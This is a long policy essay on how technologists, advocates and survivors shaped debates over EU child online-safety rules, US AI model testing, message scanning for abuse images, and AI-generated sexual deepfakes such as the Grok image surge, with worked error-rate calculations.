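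- independent bodies to check providers' risk assessments and impose penalties

The signers added that parental controls should not replace safe design.

Nine days later the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which includes some of what the specialists wanted. Xinhua's *EU proposes social media ban for children under 13* (2026) reports that very large platforms would have to show that their services are safe for children, and submit plans for an independent audit before introducing them. Providers would have to switch chatbots and AI companions off by default for minors. The audit resembles the certification that the signers requested, but it covers only the largest companies.

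The co-chairs had recommended an EU-wide age restriction up to 13 and left anything stricter to national governments, but the Commission went further. According to Smalley (2026), in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*, the Commission also wants a minimum age of 15 for opening an account. Children aged 13 and 14 could have only a "mini account" inside a parent's account, limited to an hour a day. The 140 signers had specifically warned against putting the burden of safety on parents.

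Mitchell Rutledge of CCIA Europe, which lobbies for technology companies, also raised a technical objection, that the proposal leaves security standards for checking ages to later rules. Digital rights campaigners at European Digital Rights (EDRi) worried that every adult opening an account would have to prove their age, and that people without identity papers or a smartphone would suffer most. The Commission replies that its age-checking app keeps no identity documents or biometric data. Fegert and Melchior had asked for zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving that someone is over 13 without revealing anything else. Engineers and social workers would have to judge together whether this works on a cheap phone in a family with no passports.

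The European Parliament and national governments still have to approve the proposal, and may change it.

### The White House and the federal testers, autumn 2026

Technology executives had the best access in Washington. On 29 September 2026 President Trump hosted a lunch where the leaders of AI companies signed a voluntary safety pact, which he called "almost a constitution". Guests included the heads of Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD, OpenAI's president, Elon Musk and the Speaker of the House, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026).

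Mackenzie Austin criticised the arrangement in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026). The pact lets the companies meet regularly to agree safety standards. They had feared that such meetings might break competition law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up a standards body funded by the laboratories. They modelled it on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves but, unlike that body, it would not answer to a federal agency.

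Austin slightly overstates the companies' freedom. The Federal Trade Commission had already opened an investigation of several signatories, and its chairman sits on the president's new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The companies are therefore both partners of the government and suspects, and Austin objects that officials can decide privately which role applies.

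The government also has its own technologists, who have no product to sell. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, tests new models. According to ABC News, its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A new director left within days in April, a replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since. By August it had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and members of Congress were asking why.

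In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help run the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

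Critics fear that officials will alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the testers more of the attention and money they need. Even OpenAI, whose products the centre tests, had asked the government to give the centre more support. Neither side has much evidence yet, but the public cannot judge the testers' independence while the test results stay secret.

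### Should governments defer to technologists?

One argument for letting technologists settle policy questions is that politicians often do not understand the technology. Congressman Ted Lieu, who trained as a computer scientist, wants a specialist agency because, as Mittelsteadt quotes him, "legislators lack the necessary knowledge to set laws and guidelines". Mittelsteadt agrees that the shortage of expertise is serious. In one survey, 87% of government leaders said their agencies had significant gaps in AI resources, and half of agencies reported that a lack of expertise had caused an AI project to fail. He also cites the federal health insurance website, which failed at its launch in 2013.

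Technologists can also tell lawmakers when a rule will not work. Australia bans younger teenagers from social media, but researchers working for its government found that 61% of those aged 12 to 15 could still use accounts on major platforms. Engineers who know how age checks fail could have predicted some of this, and may be able to design better checks. A rule that cannot be enforced protects no one, and may do harm if parents trust it and become less watchful.

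Speed is the weakest of the usual arguments for relying on technologists. Thirteen independent experts, chosen largely for their knowledge of AI, led work on the European code of practice, which took more than nine months from the first meeting to the final text. The child-safety panel, led by two health researchers, reported four months after it first met. The White House pact was quick because few people had to agree to it and it isn't binding.

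Mittelsteadt argues against deferring to technologists because they do not know everything they are asked about. He counted 26 members on the committee that advised the White House on AI, four of whom had non-technical backgrounds. His best example is a task force on whether the government should supply researchers with computing power. Congress required its 12 members to be technical experts. Their 104-page report described in detail how to run such a service but had only two paragraphs on whether high costs kept researchers out. Mittelsteadt thinks that was a question for economists, and that market research mostly shows computing costs are not a serious barrier. University researchers who cannot afford to train a large model would dispute that, but the task force should have examined the question.

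In *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, Serena Oduro and Tamara Kneese of the research institute Data & Society argue that safety is partly a social question. They describe two crashes of self-driving cars on public roads. Investigators found that both cars had adequate safety features, but the human operators rarely used them or hesitated to. An engineer who tested only the features would have passed both cars. Oduro and Kneese have a stake in this argument because they work in the field they want governments to hire from, but the crashes support it.

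Hendrik Schopmans makes the more basic argument in *The global governance of … what exactly?* (2026) that experts, including those from civil society, have competed to define what AI is, what problems it causes and how to govern it, and so have partly created what policy governs. The European code is a clear example. Its drafters defined systemic risk by reference to the most advanced capabilities, so a child-protection worker could attend every meeting and still be raising risks that the code treated as optional. Jasanoff and Wynne raised the same objection to Collins and Evans in 2003, when they asked who decides what the question is.

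But Schopmans's argument does not favour any one group. Fegert and Melchior's definition of their subject also affected what they proposed. They started from child development and a president's question about age limits, and arrived at a rule about age. A panel of privacy lawyers might have started from the data that platforms collect from everyone.

It also helps to separate technologists from technology companies. Mittelsteadt's count groups academic computer scientists with Silicon Valley executives. In New York the academic computer scientists wanted the city to reveal more, and in 2026 the government's own testers lost their public voice while executives had lunch at the White House. A government that listens to chief executives is deferring to a product's owners, who may not pass on what their engineers know.

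The advocates have a similar problem, because nobody elected them. The 140 signers of the September statement work for children, but most children have never heard of them. Child Helpline International, the Bundesjugendring and EDRi all speak up for young people but disagree about age limits. A long list of signatures shows that organisations agree, but many of them belong to the same networks. Advocates sometimes respond by citing opinion polls. Austin cites one in which 86% of Americans wanted independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down. The European Commission uses another, in which 92% of Europeans wanted better protection for children online to be a priority, to support a law that EDRi opposes. Neither poll included a choice between the actual proposals.

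Elected politicians have a better claim to decide than specialists do, even when the two disagree. That claim is strongest when voters can see what the specialists said. The signers of the September statement published their requests, so anyone can compare them with the law the European Parliament eventually passes. The American testers' findings on the newest models are not public, so voters cannot tell whether the White House is following them.

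## Cryptographers, child-protection charities and survivors on message scanning, 2021 to 2026

Since 2021, cryptographers and child-protection charities in Europe have argued about whether software should search private photos and messages for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Survivors of this abuse have spoken on both sides. Specialists on each side published what they told politicians, which made the dispute much easier for voters to follow.

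The argument is hardest where a service uses end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read it. The company carrying the message therefore cannot compare its contents with a list of known images. Client-side scanning instead checks the picture on the phone, before encryption or after decryption.

### Apple's plan for the iPhone

Apple announced a plan to check photos on the iPhone on 5 August 2021, as New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021) recounts. It covered only pictures on their way to Apple's storage service, iCloud Photos. Apple (2021) described the steps:

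1. Apple would collect hashes, the digital fingerprints of known abuse images, from at least two child-safety organisations in different countries. It would keep only the hashes that appeared on both lists and install them, in encrypted form, with the iPhone's operating system.
2. When a photo was about to go to iCloud Photos, the phone would compute its hash with a program called NeuralHash and compare it with the list. The phone would not learn the result, but would send it to Apple in encrypted form with the photo.
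3. Apple's servers could open these results only if an account had at least 30 matches. The phone would add decoys so that Apple could not count the matches below that number.
4. Human reviewers would then look at small copies of the matching pictures. If they showed abuse, Apple would close the account and report it to NCMEC, the American centre that collects such reports.

Unlike the seller in the school example, Apple intended to publish its threshold and let people look it up on their own phones.

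Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million harmless photographs, and three of them matched the list. None of about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults matched, but a test of that size can only rule out error rates above roughly one in 170,000. Apple assumed an error rate of one in a million for the real system and called this a safety margin of two orders of magnitude, or 100 times. The assumed rate is about 33 times the rate measured on the harmless photographs.

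At one error in a million, a person with 100,000 photos would have almost a one in ten chance of at least one false match. If 30 matches are required and the errors are independent, the risk of a false alarm stays below one in a trillion for libraries of up to about 5.7 million photos. But the errors may not be independent. Someone who takes 40 nearly identical pictures of one scene could get 40 false matches at once, and the reviewers would have to catch that.

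NCMEC supported Apple's plan. Marita Rodriguez, one of its executives, thanked Apple's staff in a memo that soon leaked, and told them to expect "the screeching voices of the minority". The critics included prominent cryptographers. In October, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) argued in *Bugs in our Pockets* that client-side scanning creates serious security and privacy risks for everyone and gives the police little help. Their co-authors included Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, who helped to invent the encryption methods that protect online banking.

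Critics of Apple's scanning plan thought that the scanning could fail, that offenders could evade it, and that governments could abuse it. Apple could not inspect the images on the list because American law did not allow it to hold them, and it had planned for someone adding the wrong pictures, by mistake or under pressure. It would require each image's hash, or digital fingerprint, to come from two countries, so that one government could not add a picture of a protest banner, for example. But this was Apple's own rule, and critics feared that a legislature could order the company to drop it.

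Vanessa Teague, another co-author, had in 2017 wanted Facebook to compute hashes on victims' own phones. Her two positions are consistent, because victims would have chosen which pictures to hash for their own protection, whereas under Apple's plan phones would have checked their owners' pictures on behalf of somebody else.

Within two weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted a version of NeuralHash from existing iPhones and made two different pictures with the same hash. Apple replied that the extracted version was not final, and that its servers would run a second check with a different program. In 2017, Facebook's security chief, Alex Stamos, had predicted this kind of attack on any hashing program that ran on people's phones.

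Apple had announced a separate feature for its Messages app at the same time. It would warn children about sexually explicit pictures and, if parents opted in, alert them when a child under 13 viewed or sent one anyway. Civil society groups pointed out that some parents are dangerous, particularly to gay and transgender children. Apple removed the parental alert before releasing the feature.

Apple postponed the photo scanning in early September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, on the day it offered end-to-end encryption for iCloud Photos. In 2023 it told the Heat Initiative, a group campaigning for scanning, that searching everybody's photos would give data thieves new openings and could lead to demands for wider searches. The cryptographers had made much the same arguments in 2021. They and NCMEC could only try to persuade Apple, which was free to start the scheme or drop it. Apple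 made 267 reports of suspected abuse to NCMEC in 2023, while Google, which scans much of what its users store, made about 1.5 million.

### The European proposal and the scientists' letter

Companies had been scanning unencrypted messages in Europe for years when, in December 2020, EU privacy rules began to cover messaging services and put the practice in legal doubt. Facebook stopped scanning messages there. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that compiles lists of abuse images, says reports from services in the EU fell by 58% in 18 weeks because less abuse was detected, not because there was less abuse. In 2021 the EU passed a temporary exemption that let companies scan voluntarily.

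In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a permanent law that would have let authorities order a company to search its service for known and new child abuse images and for grooming. Grooming is when an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. The draft also covered encrypted messages, through client-side scanning (Rudl, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, 2026). Opponents called the proposal "chat control", and within a month 73 organisations had asked the Commission to withdraw it (Statewatch, *European Commission must withdraw new law to uphold online privacy*, 2022).

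Technologists soon organised as well. CDT's *Letter from Public Interest Technologists* (2023) called software for finding new images or grooming far too unreliable for such a sensitive use. On 4 July 2023 more than 300 scientists from over 30 countries told the European Parliament and the member states to drop the proposal. The German news site netzpolitik.org published their letter in *Chatkontrolle ist der falsche Weg* (2023).

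The scientists' main technical point, which Stamos had already made, was that attackers who can study a hashing program can learn to fool it. They added that someone could use a false match to frame an innocent person. Researchers had by then published attacks on PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and a Facebook program called PDQ. The scientists did not expect anyone to build a reliable scanner for people's phones within 10 to 20 years.

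The signers were even more doubtful about AI tools for finding new abuse images and grooming, which nobody had openly evaluated. They predicted that offenders would move to other services and that governments would extend the scanning to terrorism, then to other crimes and finally to dissent. They wanted the EU to make it easier for users to report abuse instead, because they believed that users' complaints, not AI, lead to the discovery of new material.

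The scientists mistakenly wrote in the letter that Apple had withdrawn its system after less than two weeks because people had already "hijacked and manipulated" it. The system never ran on customers' photos, and researchers had manipulated only a copy of the hashing program. Apple postponed the system after about four weeks and abandoned it 16 months after announcing it.

### The charity's reply

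The Canadian Centre for Child Protection answered the following week in *Claims by academic group calling for EU to abandon CSAM-blocking policies*. The charity's IT director wrote the reply, so technologists were disputing the views of other technologists. He stressed his team's experience with the tools that the scientists criticised, writing, "Our expertise is not theoretical, it is applied". The scientists also set limits on whose expertise counted, as only people with a relevant doctorate or an equivalent distinction could sign a later letter of theirs.

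Several of his objections were good. The scientists had asked for an "acceptable" number of errors without giving a number. They had predicted millions of errors a day without showing how they reached that figure, while complaining that nobody had evaluated the tools. He argued that people accept speed cameras and airport scanners, which also make mistakes, and set up procedures to handle the errors. He also saw no sign of the false alarms and government abuse that people had warned about when companies adopted PhotoDNA.

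Some of his other replies were weaker. He pointed out that client-side scanning leaves the encryption itself untouched. This is mathematically true, but people use encrypted messaging so that nobody else learns what they send, and a phone that reports certain pictures defeats that purpose. He also noted that Apple already checked for nudity on children's phones, but Apple says that feature never sends reports to the company or the police.

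His experience also covers only part of the question. The charity runs Project Arachnid, which searches the public internet and the dark web for known images and asks the companies hosting them to take them down. Abuse images are much more common on the sites it searches than in family group chats, so a tool that works well for Arachnid might produce mostly false alarms in private messages. The scientists were experts in breaking hashes but had much less experience of finding abused children. They were also too dismissive of AI, since Google's image classifier, which the charity's director cited, flags images that nobody has identified before.

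### The Phoenix 11

The scientists were least prepared for the reply from the Phoenix 11, a group of survivors whose abusers had recorded the abuse and, in most cases, put it online. In *We Are Those Children*, the group wrote that, as far as it could tell, the scientists had not consulted any survivors or survivors' organisations.

The survivors asked why discussions of privacy were not about the victims. Strangers have copied and traded pictures of their abuse for years, and will go on doing so. The scientists had acknowledged the lifelong harm that survivors suffer, but they wrote only about the privacy of people who send messages. The survivors noticed this omission, which expertise in cryptography would not have revealed.

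The survivors were less fair about what the scientists wanted. The scientists had proposed using existing laws to improve users' complaints, but the survivors took them to be arguing that governments should not bother with laws that criminals can evade. The survivors also thought that people who give personal data to advertisers could hardly object to scanning, though someone might reasonably accept targeted advertisements and still object to software that can report them to the police.

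The scientists did not need to consult survivors to claim that an attacker can fool PhotoDNA, since survivors have no special knowledge of that. But the scientists had also offered a "professional recommendation" that the law should not go forward, and this depended on how they weighed the harm to victims against the harm to everyone else. The Phoenix 11 knew far more about the harm to victims than the scientists did.

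### One in 50 billion and 99.9%

Charities that supported the regulation often cited two accuracy figures, which measure different things. They said PhotoDNA wrongly matches only one picture in 50 billion, and that AI finds new abuse images with 99.9% accuracy.

Farid, one of PhotoDNA's developers, expected it to have a false positive rate of one in 50 billion. He probably calculated that rate, because confirming it directly would require scanning around 150 billion harmless pictures without a single error. Apple's measured rate for NeuralHash, three in 100 million, is 1,500 times higher. Both figures could be right, because the programs and thresholds differ, but neither covers pictures altered to cause a false match.

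The 99.9% figure is the precision that Thorn, an American non-profit, measured in its own test of its detection software. At that setting the software found 80% of the abuse images in the test data. The Commission repeated the 99.9% figure in its 2022 assessment of the proposal.

If half of the test pictures showed abuse, a program that finds 80% of them with 99.9% precision wrongly flags about 0.08% of the harmless ones. This is an excellent result, but precision would be much lower in private messages, where abuse images are rare, as it was for the school's alerts.

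If people send a billion pictures and one in a million is illegal, there are 1,000 illegal pictures. The table shows what would happen if each kind of detector caught 90% of them. For hash matching, it assumes that all 1,000 are already on the list.

| Detector | False positive rate | Illegal pictures caught | Harmless pictures flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI classifier | 0.1% | 900 | 999,999 | 0.09% |
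| Hash matching, Apple's test result | 3 in 100 million | 900 | 30 | 97% |
| Hash matching, Farid's estimate | 1 in 50 billion | 900 | 0.02 | nearly 100% |

If one picture in a million were illegal and the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless picture in 1,000, it would flag about 1,100 harmless pictures for every illegal one it caught. Nobody knows what share of pictures is really illegal, so this is only a rough guide. If the share were one in 10,000, about 8% of the alarms would be right. At one in a million, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 1.1 million for half the alarms to be right.

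The table supports the scientists' claim that scanning a single large app for new images could generate millions of errors a day, but not their further claim of hundreds of millions of errors from scanning billions of items. The second figure would require an error rate of several per cent, which is conceivable for software that scans conversations for signs of grooming but far too high for a good image classifier.

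The scientists' doubts about hash matching mainly concern deliberate attacks. It makes few mistakes with ordinary pictures, even at Apple's higher error rate. Offenders can evade it by editing their pictures, but PhotoDNA's millions of matches suggest that many do not. The scientists have nevertheless grown more critical of hash matching. Nearly 500 of them, from 34 countries, signed a letter in September 2025, after a new draft had narrowed the scanning to images and web addresses (Help Net Security, *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*). They thought that no filter could find known or new images among hundreds of millions of users with acceptable accuracy, according to a passage reproduced in Muffett's *it is simply not feasible to perform detection*. The table supports them on new images. For known images, they would need to explain what they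 mean by "acceptable".

According to vrypan (2026), a blogger who opposes the law, a study for the European Parliament reached a similar conclusion about error rates and found that classifiers perform poorly on pictures teenagers share consensually with each other.

### What the police receive

Companies usually have people check the classifier's alarms before reporting anyone. At ten seconds per picture, about 350 reviewers working eight-hour days could check the million alarms in the table. A large company could afford that. The police would then see far fewer false alarms, but strangers would have looked at almost a million private, legal pictures.

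Even after such checks, many reports are of no use to the police. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 205,700 reports through NCMEC in 2024 and found that 48% were not relevant under German criminal law. Irish police received 4,192 reports in 2020. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which obtained the figures, found that 852 of the reports contained abuse images and 471 were false positives.

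These figures do not measure the error rate of hash matching, though they are sometimes presented that way. A picture can match the list correctly and still be legal in Germany, because the list follows American definitions. Other reports concern new images, come from users, or lack the information an investigator needs.

The useful 52% of the German reports came to more than 106,000 in a single year. Britain's National Crime Agency has estimated that reports from technology companies lead to about 800 arrests a month and help to protect about 1,200 children. These figures do not separate hash matches from classifier alerts. Because matching known images produced most reports for years, the figures are better evidence for that method than for the more disputed tools.

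Scanning can also harm an innocent person even when everyone follows the procedure. In 2022 the New York Times reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his son's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture and the company closed his account. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore it.

### Facts and values

Some of the disagreements are technical. Cryptographers can show whether an attacker could fool a hash, and statisticians can estimate how many alarms would be false. The scientists' warning that client-side scanning acts like spyware and gives adversaries easy access to a phone is also a technical claim, and the Canadian charity was right to call it exaggerated. Any additional program gives attackers another target, but a program that checks pictures does not give them control of the phone.

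Cryptographers have no special authority to predict whether governments would widen the scanning, because that is a question about politics. There is some evidence for each side. Companies have extended hash matching from child abuse to terrorist propaganda and, through StopNCII, to intimate pictures that people never agreed to share. This is the kind of growth the scientists predicted, but so far it has mostly affected material that few people would defend.

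Nobody can calculate how many private pictures a stranger should look at to find one abused child. A parent whose child is missing and a teenager who has sent an intimate photograph to a partner may answer very differently, and both have a stake in the decision. The charity complained that the scientists never said how many errors they would accept, but it gave no number either. Politicians need a figure for each kind of scanning, because one wrong alarm for every 30 correct ones is very different from 1,100 wrong alarms for every correct one.

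A legislature can also raise the share of correct alarms by limiting scanning to suspects. Suppose a judge let the police have a million messages from suspects scanned, and 1% of them contained abuse images. The same classifier would raise 9,000 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so about 90% of the alarms would be correct. The scientists recommended this kind of targeting in 2023, and the European Parliament has asked for something similar. But targeted scanning cannot find people whom nobody suspects yet. Charities want large-scale scanning because many investigations begin with a company's report about someone previously unknown to the police.

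### Who stands where, and why

When Apple announced its plan, security specialists and child advocates were each divided over it, as iMore's *Apple Child Safety & CSAM Detection* noted at the time. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical experts in British intelligence and cyber security, argued in 2022 that client-side scanning could be made safe enough to use. Farid also supports scanning.

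Survivors disagree as well. Alexander Hanff, a privacy campaigner who was abused as a child, opposes scanning private messages because survivors rely on confidential conversations to find help. Germany's child-protection association, the Kinderschutzbund, told the German parliament in 2023 that scanning encrypted messages without suspicion was disproportionate, though it supported searching for abuse images elsewhere online. By contrast, Germany's coalition for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child signed a statement in 2026 calling for detection at scale.

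Both camps have interests. Thorn sells detection software to companies, and a law requiring scanning would give it more customers. The IWF receives membership fees from technology firms that use its lists. NCMEC depends heavily on American government funding and accepts donations from technology companies. But most signatories of the 2026 statement, such as women's shelters, helplines and foster-care associations, have no scanning product to sell.

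On the other side, the Center for Democracy & Technology accepts money from large technology companies, which would have to pay for compulsory scanning and answer for its mistakes. Its European office helps run the Global Encryption Coalition with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser (*GEC Steering Committee Statement on 1 July Text*, 2025). The scientists seldom have a product at stake, but their careers are in encryption, and they complained in 2023 that the law would undermine European research in their field. Several technology companies already scan unencrypted messages and want legal protection for doing so, which means the industry does not belong neatly to either camp.

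These interests do not affect the arithmetic in the table, which anyone can check. They matter more for claims that outsiders cannot test, such as Thorn's 99.9% figure, which depends on pictures that few people may legally possess. An independent laboratory with legal access to such pictures could measure and publish the main tools' error rates.

### The lapse of April 2026

By November 2025, opponents of compulsory scanning had won a good deal. The European Parliament had rejected the scanning of encrypted messages in 2023, and after years of argument the member states agreed on a draft that made scanning voluntary instead of a general duty (Tsai 2025, *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate*). Some scientists objected to voluntary scanning too, according to heise's *Cybersecurity Experts*. The letters may have influenced the politicians, but digital rights groups and several governments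 had also opposed the original plan.

The temporary exemption was due to expire on 3 April 2026, and the EU failed to renew it in time. In Eurochild's *This is sadly no April Fool's joke* (2026), a coalition of 247 organisations condemned the failure as "deeply alarming and irresponsible". The coalition predicted that reports would drop as they had in 2021, police would lose leads and children would remain with their abusers. It also cited polls showing that EU citizens support detection. The coalition's list repeats at least three organisations, which hardly affects its weight.

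The exemption returned in July as Regulation 2026/1881. Rudl says the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, used a political manoeuvre to get it through. The new law lasts until 3 April 2028 and does not apply to end-to-end encrypted messages, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo scan voluntarily. Once somebody publishes the figures, the gap of almost four months could provide better evidence than the 2021 gap of what the police lose without scanning.

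### The talks in December 2026

The Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states, are still negotiating the permanent law. Talks on 29 September ended without agreement on private messages. The Parliament wants companies to search only the messages of specific suspects, with a judge's approval, and only for known images. At least nine countries want companies to be free to search everyone's unencrypted messages for known images, new images and grooming. Others would accept a narrower list, according to a German diplomatic cable that leaked in November.

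That cable also records the governments' arguments. Spain's representative mentioned more than 1,000 abuse videos that campaigners had found on TikTok. These are a good reason to search TikTok, but public videos reveal little about what people send in private. France presented the exclusion of encrypted messages as a concession to the Parliament, and the member states want something in return.

Ireland, which chairs the Council until the end of the year, considered bypassing the Parliament's negotiators and taking the matter to the leaders of its political groups. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, said the strategy worried her and that the courts would strike down any law allowing mass surveillance. The Irish government denied contacting the group leaders.

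The protection of encrypted messages is also in doubt again. A document leaked on 1 December contains an Irish proposal to remove the explicit exclusion of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that the German Bar Association warned this could allow client-side scanning. The association's president wants searches only with concrete suspicion and a judge's order, and protection for conversations between lawyers and clients.

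On the same day 594 scientists published another letter, which The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026) describes. They called hash matching "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed" and supported the Parliament's plan to search only suspects whom a court has identified. They compared general scanning to a camera in every living room that sends domestic disputes to the police. The Canadian charity had compared client-side scanning to a smoke alarm. Both comparisons are poor, because the scanning program can report the device's owner, which a smoke alarm can't do, and it looks for particular pictures instead of recording everything.

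*Más de 650 científicos y expertos en seguridad advierten de los peligros* (Alvy, 2026) reports that more than 650 people had signed by the following day. *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that the IWF told the Irish government that same day that children's safety was at risk unless it reached a deal without delay.

The next round of talks is on 8 December. If it fails, the temporary law will continue to apply until April 2028. From 1 February 2027, companies that scan under it must publish their number of matches, error rates and false positives, according to Alexandersson's *Chat Control 2* (2026). The Commission is due to evaluate the temporary law a year later.

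## Victim specialists and AI-generated sexual images, 2017 to 2026

Since 2017 people have used AI to make sexual images of real women and children, by putting a face on someone else's body or "undressing" an ordinary photograph. Politicians and engineers at first treated these deepfakes mainly as a form of deception. Researchers and campaigners who worked on violence against women saw them as sexual abuse, which called for different remedies.

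### A lie or an abuse

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user, "deepfakes", who posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses in late 2017. Much of the first policy response concerned politics and deception. In 2019 Texas made it a crime to publish a deepfake video shortly before an election to influence the result. Facebook helped run a contest for detection software, whose best entry classified about 65% of the final test videos correctly. In January 2020 the company banned edited videos that could mislead viewers into thinking someone had said something they had not.

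Detectors and labels are a sensible response to a forged speech, but they do much less for a woman whose colleagues share a sexual video of her even though they know it is fake. Some legislators recognised this early, including Virginia's, who extended the state's law on non-consensual sexual images to altered pictures in 2019.

The early counts supported the specialists. Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, in *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), found 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic. Everyone shown on the pornographic sites they studied was a woman. Their employer, Deeptrace, sold detection software, and it found so much pornography partly because it searched pornographic sites. *The Ethical Implications of AI in Creative Industries* (2025) repeats a later count by the website Home Security Heroes, which put the pornographic share at 98% in 2023 and the growth in deepfake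 videos since 2019 at more than 550%. Neither count is a random sample of the internet, but only an enormous bias could reverse the 2019 ratio of 24 to 1.

Such pictures also became easier to make. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), an Oxford study, found nearly 35,000 downloadable models for making pictures of particular people, and 96% of the models targeted women.

### What the developers felt responsible for

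Many of the first face-swapping programs were open source, with published code that volunteers improved. Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, interviewed contributors to one deepfake project about the ethics of their work.

Many open-source programmers believe that anyone should be free to run a program for any purpose, a principle they call Freedom 0. The contributors shared this belief, and also tended to think that technology is neutral and that deepfakes would have arrived without them. They therefore felt more responsible for harms caused by how they built the software than for harms caused by how people used it. But the harm to women in fake pornography comes almost entirely from use. Publishing the code, a standard way to let outsiders find flaws, also gives abusers the tool.

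The contributors had a point, because nobody can recall code once thousands of people have copied it, and the developers of one project can't speak for all others. But developers keep some influence over what a program's instructions demonstrate and which users get help. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, describe two projects that used this influence differently. FaceSwap declares "zero tolerance" for sexual content, although nothing in the program prevents it. The makers of DeepFaceLab also built MrDeepFakes, a pornography site, to encourage people to use their code, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that tools are neutral.

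### Tools that the official guidance misses

Ding and Suresh start from the survivors' position and ask whether the technical measures governments recommend would stop AI-generated sexual images from being made. They compared a 2024 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) with the tools abusers use, including nearly 200 "nudifying" programs, and found three gaps.

Much of NIST's advice is about transparency, such as watermarks and records of where a picture came from. But the makers of fake pornography often label it as fake themselves. Ding and Suresh quote one who thought a woman would suffer no damage because she could simply say the video was not of her. They cite a study of public attitudes in which people thought such videos no less wrong when they were labelled as fictional.

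NIST groups sexual images of children with those of adults. Software can search a training set for known child abuse images because all such images are illegal and police and charities keep lists of them. No comparable list exists for images of adults, because nobody can tell from a picture whether the person in it consented.

The third gap concerns prompts. NIST suggests blocking certain words and having testers try to get round the blocks, which works for a system that takes written instructions. But the user of a nudifying program supplies only a photograph. Because nudifying is the program's only purpose, its developers are very unlikely to test it for misuse.

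Ding and Suresh base their argument on documents and did not test any of the measures, but they make a persuasive case for looking beyond the software. They point out that search engines list the tools, payment companies process the fees and GitHub hosts the code. MrDeepFakes, which had 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, closed in 2025 after an essential service provider withdrew. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) takes up this approach, using more than a hundred sources to map the whole system of tools and suppliers so that people can study how an action against one part affects the others.

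Ding and Suresh worried that the guidance would regulate only large companies' models. Eight months later, a large company's model produced the largest known surge of AI-generated sexual images.

### Fifteen groups warn about Grok

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned X (formerly Twitter). In August 2025 xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and video tool with a "Spicy" mode that could produce nudity. In Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), fifteen organisations asked federal and state authorities to investigate the tool. Most worked on consumer protection, privacy or children's issues. EPIC's *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Elon Musk's Grok AI Tool* (2025) shows that the Sexual Violence Prevention Association and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation also signed.

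At that point, Spicy mode did not work on real photographs that users uploaded. The groups warned that allowing this would be even more worrying, according to EPIC's *Consumer safety groups are demanding an FTC investigation into Grok’s ‘Spicy’ mode* (2025).

On 24 December Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit pictures on the site. They did not need permission from the person who had posted the picture. Users soon began asking for women and girls in bikinis, and then in less clothing. The results appeared publicly, usually under the woman's own post.

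Winters (2026), in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*, repeated the coalition's request on 5 January. He blamed "foreseeable and purposeful choices by individuals at the company" and rejected the idea that the AI had gone rogue. The August letter is good evidence for "foreseeable" because its signers, without access to the system, had identified the dangerous feature more than four months before X introduced something very like it.

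### Measuring the flood

Three teams measured what happened next. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* (2026), written for the European non-profit AI Forensics, was the first large analysis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) used a random sample from a longer period. The New York Times did its own count, which Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported the same day in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

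| | Period | Images examined | What counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% | None given |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Realistic images of people in sexual poses, underwear, swimwear or similar | 65% | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | 41% | 1.8 million of 4.4 million |

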